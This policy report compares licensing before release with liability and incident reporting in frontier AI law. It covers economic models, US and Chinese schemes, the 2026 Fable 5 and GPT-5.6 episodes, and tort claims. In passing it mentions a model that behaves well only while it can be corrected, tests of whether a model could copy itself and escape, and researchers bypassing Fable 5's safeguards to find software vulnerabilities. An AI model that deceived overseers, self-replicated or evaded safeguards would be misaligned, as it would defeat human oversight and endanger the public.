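# Licensing before release, or liability and incident reporting after harm, in frontier AI law

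## Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

Frontier AI law governs the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which policymakers call frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It addresses the risk of severe, large-scale harm, such as help with a biological weapon, an attack on power or water systems, or a model that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can stop. Governments can address these risks in two ways. Ex ante regulation binds a developer before any harm occurs, through licences, required tests and safety standards. Ex post regulation applies after an event, through damages, penalties or a duty to report what happened.

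Economists have compared rules that act before harm with rules that act after it since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary dangers such as cars, drugs and factory smoke. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI. The assumption that applies least well is that society survives each accident and can adjust afterwards, and much of the disagreement over frontier AI law is about whether to accept it.

### From licence to insurance claim

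Licensing acts earliest. It makes training or releasing a model unlawful until an authority approves, so a developer that has received no answer must wait. A mandatory test or standard also acts before harm, but the developer needs no approval and may go ahead once it has met the requirement. A developer that skips a required test breaks the law even if no harm follows.

A transparency duty is lighter. The developer must publish or file information about its safety practices and may then proceed. Even when the report is due before release, the authority cannot block the release as it could under a licence. A company could report an alarming test result on Monday and release the model on Tuesday without breaching a pure transparency duty. Protection depends on how others respond to the report. Customers may decline to buy, a legislature may tighten the rules, and a court may later treat the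 report as evidence of what the company knew.

An incident report is due after something has gone wrong, even if no one was injured. Incident reporting is therefore one of the few ex post instruments that can cover near misses. Some proposals would also allow punitive damages for them.

Liability applies later still, when a court orders whoever caused a harm to pay the victims. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes strict liability, under which the injurer pays however much care it took, from negligence, under which it pays only if its care fell below a standard the court sets. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. A court must observe the harm under either rule, but under negligence it must also work out how much care was right and how much the injurer took. For a frontier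 model, that would mean deciding how many months of adversarial testing were enough.

Insurance pays out last but starts with a contract signed before anything happens, so it belongs partly at each end of the order. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its policyholders, charge the risky ones more and refuse the worst. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats these as ways for insurers to act as private regulators, and sets against them moral hazard, the loss of caution that follows when somebody else bears the cost. (Trout works for an AI insurance company.)

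Whether a rule acts before harm also depends on which event triggers it. A rule that begins at public release, such as a release licence, acts before the public is exposed to the model but too late to prevent harm during internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company. A licence to train would cover that period.

Few laws rely only on rules that act before harm or only on rules that act after it. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out that economists usually treated the two as substitutes, while American law kept using them together. Drug makers must run specified tests before the Food and Drug Administration licenses a medicine, and they still face strict products liability after it goes on sale. Federal law tells companies where and how to dispose of hazardous waste, and a separate statute makes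 them pay for the damage it does. AI law is developing in the same way. California's SB 53, for example, combines a transparency duty with incident reports. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a law relies on each kind of rule than to sort laws into one kind or the other.

### One try or many

People who disagree about how much weight to give licensing, liability and incident reporting often also disagree about how AI will fail. Some think the first catastrophic failure may allow no correction. Others expect mostly partial failures that companies and governments can learn from, as airlines and their regulators learned from crashes.

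Someone who holds the single-try view has little use for law that acts after harm. Damages cannot remedy a harm that leaves nobody to pay or nobody to receive the money. Regulators usually learn from each accident what to forbid next time, but they cannot do so after an unrecoverable harm. A company also has no reason to fear a judgment that no court will survive to issue, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it in advance. On this view, any protection has to come from rules already in force when the model runs.

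On the many-try view, the greater danger is a badly designed rule. Legislators who write a standard before anyone has seen how frontier models fail have to guess, and they may require a test that misses the real hazard or choose a measure that stops tracking it. Several laws, for example, use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls such thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to plan for updating the number and, where needed, replacing the measure. Legislators could avoid a bad guess by waiting for incidents, but the harm would then already have happened.

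Trout calls frontier AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. A young technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows yet where it needs steering, and by the time its effects are clear it is hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues draw a related lesson from the early internet, where design and governance choices locked in later ones, and they argue for building safety in early. To us, this also seems a reason to be cautious about early rules, because a badly drafted licence can outlive the reasons for it.

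The two views differ most on whether society can learn about large failures without suffering one. Bommasani and colleagues think it partly can. They count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harms, and they recommend a system for reporting adverse events because some serious harms would occur even under perfectly designed policies. They also describe some possible harms as irreversible, and note that experts disagree about how likely these are. Trout relies on a similar link between smaller and larger failures, arguing that if survivable catastrophes share causes with existential ones, work that prevents the survivable kind should also reduce the existential risk. That reasoning holds where large failures have the same causes as smaller ones that happen first. For example, engineers can learn from a model that breaks into the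 wrong server during a test. The many-try view is of little help with a model that behaves well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, because they would have no earlier failure to learn from.

A person can consistently take the single-try view of an engineered pandemic and the many-try view of faulty code. Other harms fall in between, because society survives them but money cannot put them right. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* covers some of these harms, in accidents whose victims can influence their own exposure. It finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when death or serious injury leaves compensation incomplete, and that the best policy may add safety standards to liability.

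### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard economic treatment of the choice between regulation and liability. His 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares them on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

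A small mathematical model lies behind the comparison. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets a firm spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, its own expected costs are the same sum, so it chooses the right amount of care without instruction. No official needs to know p or h. But the firm may own only y in assets, and victims may sue only with probability q. It then minimises

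x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

In the model, the firm counts harm only up to the value of what it owns, and weights that amount by the chance it expects of being sued. The regulator knows how harm varies across firms but not which firm poses which risk, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits the average firm, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little.

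The strongest argument for liability is that the party creating a risk may know more about it than a regulator does. In Shavell's example, the owner of a tree has a fair idea of how likely it is to fall on a neighbour's garage, but no agency could estimate this. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), AI developers similarly have more information than regulators and get it earlier, and some of it is know-how that would be hard to pass on even under a duty to share. Taken alone, this favours letting developers decide what care to take and holding them liable for any harm that results.

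A developer can know its AI system well without knowing how much danger it poses. Shavell extends his model to include a component of risk that the regulator can see and firms cannot, and the case for regulation grows stronger when firms underestimate it. A government might well know more than an AI company about who is trying to make a pathogen. Trout adds that overconfidence is common in a young industry full of venture-backed companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, argues that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers bear the full risk. Firms cannot weigh damages for harms they do not foresee, but regulators cannot write standards against those harms either, so the argument supports required testing, which produces new information, better than it supports any fixed safety rule.

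Whether AI developers could pay for the harm they cause depends on its size. A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages it might cause, and Shavell notes that such a firm takes too little care and engages in too much of the risky activity. Trout asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. The start-ups looked much weaker. Their annual revenues ran from under $10 million at Imbue to about $2 billion at Anthropic, and most of their assets were intangible or were their staff. Those figures date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since.

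Much here depends on the choice of $20 billion. A severe pandemic can cost trillions, more than any developer could pay. Liability can therefore deter a very large company from risking a $5 billion accident, but it does much less to deter a $5 trillion one, the kind frontier AI law mainly exists to prevent. Shavell lists several remedies, including minimum asset requirements, criminal liability and safety regulation itself; compulsory insurance is another. Trout thinks that, for the biggest developers, inability to pay matters less than other problems, in particular the race for market share and the benefit rivals get from safety research they did not pay for.

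Even a rich firm takes too little care if it expects to escape suit. In Shavell's account, this happens when a harm is hard to trace, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. At least the first of these problems applies to frontier AI. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. If the developer published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, the developer may have no record of the use either. The hospital would also have to show that the developer, and not only the hacker, caused the loss.

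The textbook correction is to raise damages to make up for the cases in which firms escape liability. If victims succeed in half of all cases, the court awards twice the harm. This fails when a firm could not pay even for the harm itself, so in the worst cases the chance of escaping liability and the inability to pay compound each other.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than licensing, because courts act only when harm has occurred while inspectors work all year. But liability is still expensive to administer, which reduces the saving. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. The saving is smaller again for frontier AI, because there are few companies to supervise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts only a handful with the computing power, capital and staff to build such models. Delay to useful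 models is probably a bigger drawback of licensing than its administrative cost.

Shavell thought the law had broadly got these choices right by leaving everyday accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI resembles the regulated hazards in that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or may escape being sued for it. But it looks more like an everyday accident in that the developer knows more about the risks than a regulator does, which is the main reason a licensing authority might do its job badly.

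### A worked example

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and that a $200 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by half a percent of $100 billion, or $500 million. That is more than the precaution costs, so society should want it.

If the developer has $10 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, however large the harm. The precaution therefore saves it half a percent of $10 billion, or $50 million, and because the precaution costs $200 million, the developer declines it. Its limited assets are enough to produce the wrong decision, even though it knows the odds exactly and expects victims to sue every time. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $40 billion to lose, or $80 billion if victims sued successfully half the time.

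A regulator could require the precaution, but the same requirement might also apply to a second model with a hundredth of the risk, where the precaution lowers the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.005%. For that model, it reduces expected harm by $5 million and still costs $200 million.

| Case | Cost of precaution | Expected saving to society | Expected saving to the developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
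| Risky model, developer able to pay in full | $200 million | $500 million | $500 million | Liability is enough |
| Risky model, developer with $10 billion | $200 million | $500 million | $50 million | Developer declines; society loses $300 million |
| Model with a hundredth of the risk, precaution required | $200 million | $5 million | At most $5 million | Rule wastes $195 million |

If the regulator cannot tell the two kinds of model apart, it must require the precaution for all models or for none. Requiring it for all is worthwhile only if at least about 39% of the models are the risky kind. With one model of each kind, requiring it for both gains society $105 million, while requiring it only for the risky one would gain $300 million. Identifying the risky model is therefore worth up to $195 million, which is a reason to require tests and disclosure even where a regulator is not ready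 to require anything else.

### Using both together

One way to combine the systems, which Shavell modelled in 1983, is to make each firm meet a minimum standard and also hold it liable for any harm it does. Liability pushes the more dangerous firms above the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower and spare the safer firms some needless expense. In Shavell's example, firms could cause $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability is $86.12 of care per firm. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard falls to $70, and it raises spending on care only at firms whose potential harm is below about $13,000. If they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance of suit, the best standard is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

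For AI, this implies that the right minimum standard depends on the harm. A light standard may be enough for losses that victims could trace to a developer and that the developer could pay for, because liability provides the rest of the protection. Protection against a catastrophe has to come almost entirely from the standard.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in the published *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They attribute the problem with negligence to uncertainty about what a court will later call reasonable care. The 1987 version considers a firm that can pay damages in full and is always sued for the harm it causes. Extra care makes an accident less likely and, if one happens, makes a finding of negligence less likely. A firm that knows the court's standard almost exactly tends to take too much care,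 because a little more can move it from almost certainly liable to almost certainly not liable. If the standard could lie almost anywhere, a little more care hardly changes the odds in court, so the firm takes too little.

Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a technology for which the legal standard of care is very uncertain. Frontier AI seems similar, since courts have little precedent on what reasonable care means for its developers. A minimum standard helps in that situation because it rules out the lowest levels of care that a firm might have hoped a court would accept. The best minimum is again below the ideal level of care. Where firms already take more care than is ideal, a minimum standard makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that the proof needed an additional mild assumption and supplied it.

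Kolstad and colleagues also allowed that regulation should be used alone when a lawsuit has no chance of success. Their example was a harm so new that its consequences are unclear, but which people suspect would be catastrophic. Holders of the single-try view describe advanced AI in similar terms.

Lawmakers must also decide whether a developer that meets the standard should still face lawsuits. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that because courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation deters firms from entering a market or trying something new. Where innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, they would have compliance reduce a firm's liability, and in some situations remove it. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to set the standard low. A low standard is safe only because liability pushes firms to take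 more care than the standard requires, and immunity for compliance would remove that pressure. If lawmakers want to offer immunity, they need to set the standard at the full level of care they want, and for frontier AI they would have to do so while knowing less about the risk than the developers do.

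## Licensing of frontier models: proposals, China's system and US practice in 2026

A government needs more knowledge to license models than to apply any other kind of rule, because officials must approve or refuse a model before the public has used it. No major AI-producing country yet has a statute that requires frontier models to be licensed because of catastrophic risk. In China, chatbots must be approved before launch, but the review mainly covers their political and social content. In 2026 the US government delayed or withdrew models made by two American companies, although it had no licensing law.

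### How a licence would work

Legislators first have to choose which models need a licence. Most proposals use the amount of computing in training, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For the usual kind of language model, the estimate is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns) that the model uses at one time, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Training a model with one trillion such parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

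A developer can avoid a computing threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model may gain much of the same ability while staying far below the threshold. A capability trigger, such as a score on a hacking test, tracks danger more closely. But developers can't test a model until it exists, so regulators can't use the score to decide who needs permission to train. A capability trigger also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. A workable compromise might be to register models by computing power before training, then require a licence for release and heavy internal use if tests find a dangerous ability.

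The developer would next file the results of dangerous-capability tests, a description of the safeguards, and a plan for protecting the model's weights from theft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that developers present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Most of the evidence would come from the developer, so the authority would need its own testers, or outside ones it trusts, with direct access to the model.

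The effect of a licensing rule depends heavily on what happens if the authority does not answer. A drug company must wait for approval however long it takes. Under US merger law, large companies notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may merge unless officials object. An understaffed AI authority would block nearly everything under the drug rule and very little under the merger rule, even with the same safety standard.

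An approval would normally carry conditions. The authority might limit the model to certain customers at first, or require the developer to monitor for misuse and report incidents. It would also have to specify which model changes need a new approval, since developers update their models often and an update can add abilities or weaken a safeguard.

Finally, the authority needs a way to withdraw the licence. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can end access within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The EU AI Act includes a power to restrict models already on the market, and California took up a shutdown power in late 2026.

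### American proposals, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit compliance. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM favoured rules for particular uses of AI over a new agency. Congress never created the agency, and by May 2025 Altman had changed position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

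The fullest early argument for a licensing system was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. The argument rests on three features of frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and capable models spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. The paper recommends safety standards, registration and reporting to keep the government informed, and a way to enforce compliance. Its enforcement options include requiring a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to develop one.

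Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and said that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. Their milder recommendations made the most progress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not require them to get approval. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025.

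Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman testify. In September 2023 they published a one-page framework for a licensing law. An independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report adverse incidents, and the body could audit applicants. Alongside licensing, the framework called for making AI companies liable to the people they harmed. It left difficult questions open, including how much risk would justify refusing a licence, and its licensing provisions never became law.

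In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers including loss of control and use of the model as a weapon, and would then propose permanent rules to Congress.

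The bill is often described as licensing, but it gives the department no power to refuse a model. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test, so the bill is a testing mandate with heavy penalties. Its advantage over the 2023 framework is that officials would learn how to test models before they had to rule on any. The bill went to a Senate committee, and Congress has not passed it. (California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did not require a licence either.)

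### China's clearance of public AI services

China has required generative AI services to get clearance before release since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. The requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. It applies regardless of computing power or capability. The measures do not cover research or a company's internal use.

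The provider first assesses its own service and files the results with the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the file and test the model before the national office completes the registration. The process is formally a filing, but it works as a licence because a provider cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the regulator accepts the filing, and authorities can order a service to stop.

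A technical standard from February 2024 set out what to test, and a national standard adopted most of its content in late 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of what it calls core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of personal rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes questions on politically delicate subjects.

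These tests have little to do with catastrophic risk. The 2024 standard advises providers to watch for models that can deceive people, replicate themselves, or help with malware or biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these abilities. A model with exceptional hacking ability could therefore pass. The tests also allow one unacceptable answer in ten, which may be tolerable for offensive content but is far too lax for the gravest dangers, such as instructions for releasing a pathogen.

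Chinese regulators had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies went on to build the strongest open-weight models. This is reasonable evidence that requiring clearance before release does not necessarily stop an industry, but much weaker evidence that officials could judge catastrophic risk. An official can recognise a forbidden political answer by reading it, but needs rare expertise to find out whether a model could help disable a power grid.

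### The American events of 2026

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's handling of frontier models as a de facto licensing system. Conner, who works at a liberal think tank, had made the full case in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. Some on the right agree, including the Foundation for American Innovation, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument in June.

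In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The White House drafted an executive order in response, but President Trump postponed signing it because he worried that such a policy could weaken the country's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allowed up to 30 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14.

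Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Officials and developers choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The order sets no further period between release to the partners and release to the public. It also provides that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

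Anthropic released two new models a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites.

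On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order came with no detailed explanation of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

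Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had often used such letters for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from specified countries, yet applied the order to foreigners of every nationality.

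Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's prompt is an export at all. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users see answers but never the weights or the code, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use a great many answers to distil a copy of the model. The essay finds this reply weak too, because a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules do not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

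Meanwhile Anthropic investigated the Amazon report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but rejected harmless requests more often. Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

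OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). On 8 July the administration consented to a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day. Google also gave the government a model before release that month (Forlini, 2026).

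The White House showed its voluntary framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the text said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single agency in charge.

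Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents in September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Its list of the records includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, which named partners cleared to use a covered model before its release (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

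### Whether the United States now licenses models

The last column of this table shows whether a developer could lawfully release a model without approval under each scheme.

| Scheme | What triggers it | Who decides | Release without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | A new independent body | Unlawful |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 bill | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests but cannot refuse | Lawful if the developer takes part in testing |
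| China's filing system | Public service in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration | Unlawful |
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | A letter naming two models | Commerce Department | Unlawful for foreign users |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Closed models with advanced cyber abilities | NSA director designates; various officials review | Lawful, but the government could respond with a directive |

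The June directive was literally licensing, since for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users. But it came three days after release and named only two models, so it worked more like a product recall than a system for approving models before release.

GPT-5.6 fits Conner's description better because the government consented before the public launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it made its decision two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models offline. The Center for American Progress treats the directive as an implicit threat to every later release. Anthropic's experience supports that reading, since officials asked the company to pause and issued an order after it did not. One case cannot establish how the government would treat the next refusal, particularly since the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military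 use of its models. The messages about cleared partners continued into September, which suggests that officials kept approving early access after both episodes ended.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on the leading companies, but the process is closer to a veto that the government can use at its discretion. In an ordinary licensing system, a developer knows the criteria and the deadline, receives reasons for a refusal, and can rely on an approval. The June order creates no rights that a company could enforce, and the export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agencies. Cooperation did not protect Anthropic either, which says that government testers helped to probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

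Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law.

### Objections to licensing, and replies

Even a well-drafted licence depends on the quality of its tests, and the Fable episode was discouraging. Government, private and company testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, yet days after launch the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a single bypass mattered. The evidence that it did not comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, although the company says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre called its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Such disputes are hard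 to settle because there is no agreed scale for rating these flaws. Anthropic and several partners have proposed one that scores a bypass on how much ability it unlocks, across how many tasks, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily anyone could find it.

Supporters can reply that regulators improve their tests by using them, and that a poor test still reveals more than none. That is a good argument for compulsory testing but a less convincing one for approval, because a government that approves a model on a poor test may falsely reassure the public. The federal test also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen could escape designation.

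Another old complaint is that licences protect established companies, which can afford the paperwork and help to write the rules. The secret framework strengthens this objection. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that cannot read the rules cannot tell when they will apply to it. According to Fortune (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. A high threshold partly answers the complaint by exempting most small developers, but it does not prevent favouritism among those above it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president letting one political party use a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence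 that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if the rules were unpublished.

Delays have so far been short. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, and Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. Critics, including Stratfor in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), worry that repeated restrictions will slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A 90-day review would be much more damaging than a 30-day one, since it could last longer than the time between one model and the next. Delay is useful for cyber risks, though, because defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. A fixed waiting period would help less against biological threats, which have no equally quick repair.

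Officials have some reason for secrecy, because published test questions would help developers train their models to pass and could show attackers where to look. That justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the definition of a covered model, the deadline or the names of those who decide. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from left and right have asked for publication. A columnist at the same outlet offers the less sinister explanation that the government hasn't yet worked out much to hide, and a seven-page framework is consistent with that.

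There may also be a constitutional reason for clear procedures. When American officials license speech, the courts require clear standards, a prompt decision and access to judicial review, and the government must justify a refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights are speech but would include these protections in any licence for them. A licence with these protections would take longer to design, but it would address most of the complaints about the events of June.

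Open-weight models are the most serious gap. According to Axios, the White House framework excludes them and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Yet a decision before release matters most for these models, because developers lose control once the weights are public (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An American licence would also not bind a foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, so the directive could not have kept that particular ability from foreign users.

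The best reply is that closed models usually acquire dangerous abilities first, so licensing them could give defenders some months before open models catch up. That delay would be worth having even though it is temporary. This argument does not justify exempting an American open-weight model that is itself at the frontier. Such an exemption would let companies avoid review by releasing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse.

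### Federal efforts to override state law

As the federal government extended its control over releases, it also tried to limit what states could require. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then turned to an executive order, issued on 11 December 2025. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, and made some federal funding conditional on states' AI legislation, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). It also directed White House advisers to seek a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws. Unlike an earlier draft, the final order expressly limited that request, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

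The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026. That case does not concern catastrophic risk. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from the same month, bears more directly on frontier models. It would create a federal framework and pre-empt state laws on model development for three years, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would place frontier models under civilian-led federal oversight.

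Congress has enacted neither, so state frontier laws remain in force. If Congress pre-empted them without enacting equally strong duties, developers would no longer have to publish the safety disclosures that states require, and the main check before release would be a voluntary framework that the public cannot read.

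## Lawsuits and liability for harm caused by AI

Disputes over releasing models in 2026 were mostly between AI companies and the federal government, but a person injured by a model can sue without waiting for either to act. Tort law, the mostly state-level rules on when one party must compensate another for harm, applies to AI developers as it does to car makers, though judges are still working out how. Families have brought most of the prominent cases so far, often after a suicide, and state governments began bringing cases too in 2026, but none of these cases arose from a catastrophe.

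### What a claimant must prove

A claimant suing for negligence must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the failure, and that the link between them is not too remote or surprising.

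In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective rather than that the maker failed to take care. American courts recognise defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, and the chatbot cases are mostly about design and warnings. In California, where many of the cases are, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is a large advantage for a claimant who can't see how the product works.

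Claimants get this advantage only if a court treats the chatbot as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. A claimant injured by a service normally has to prove negligence.

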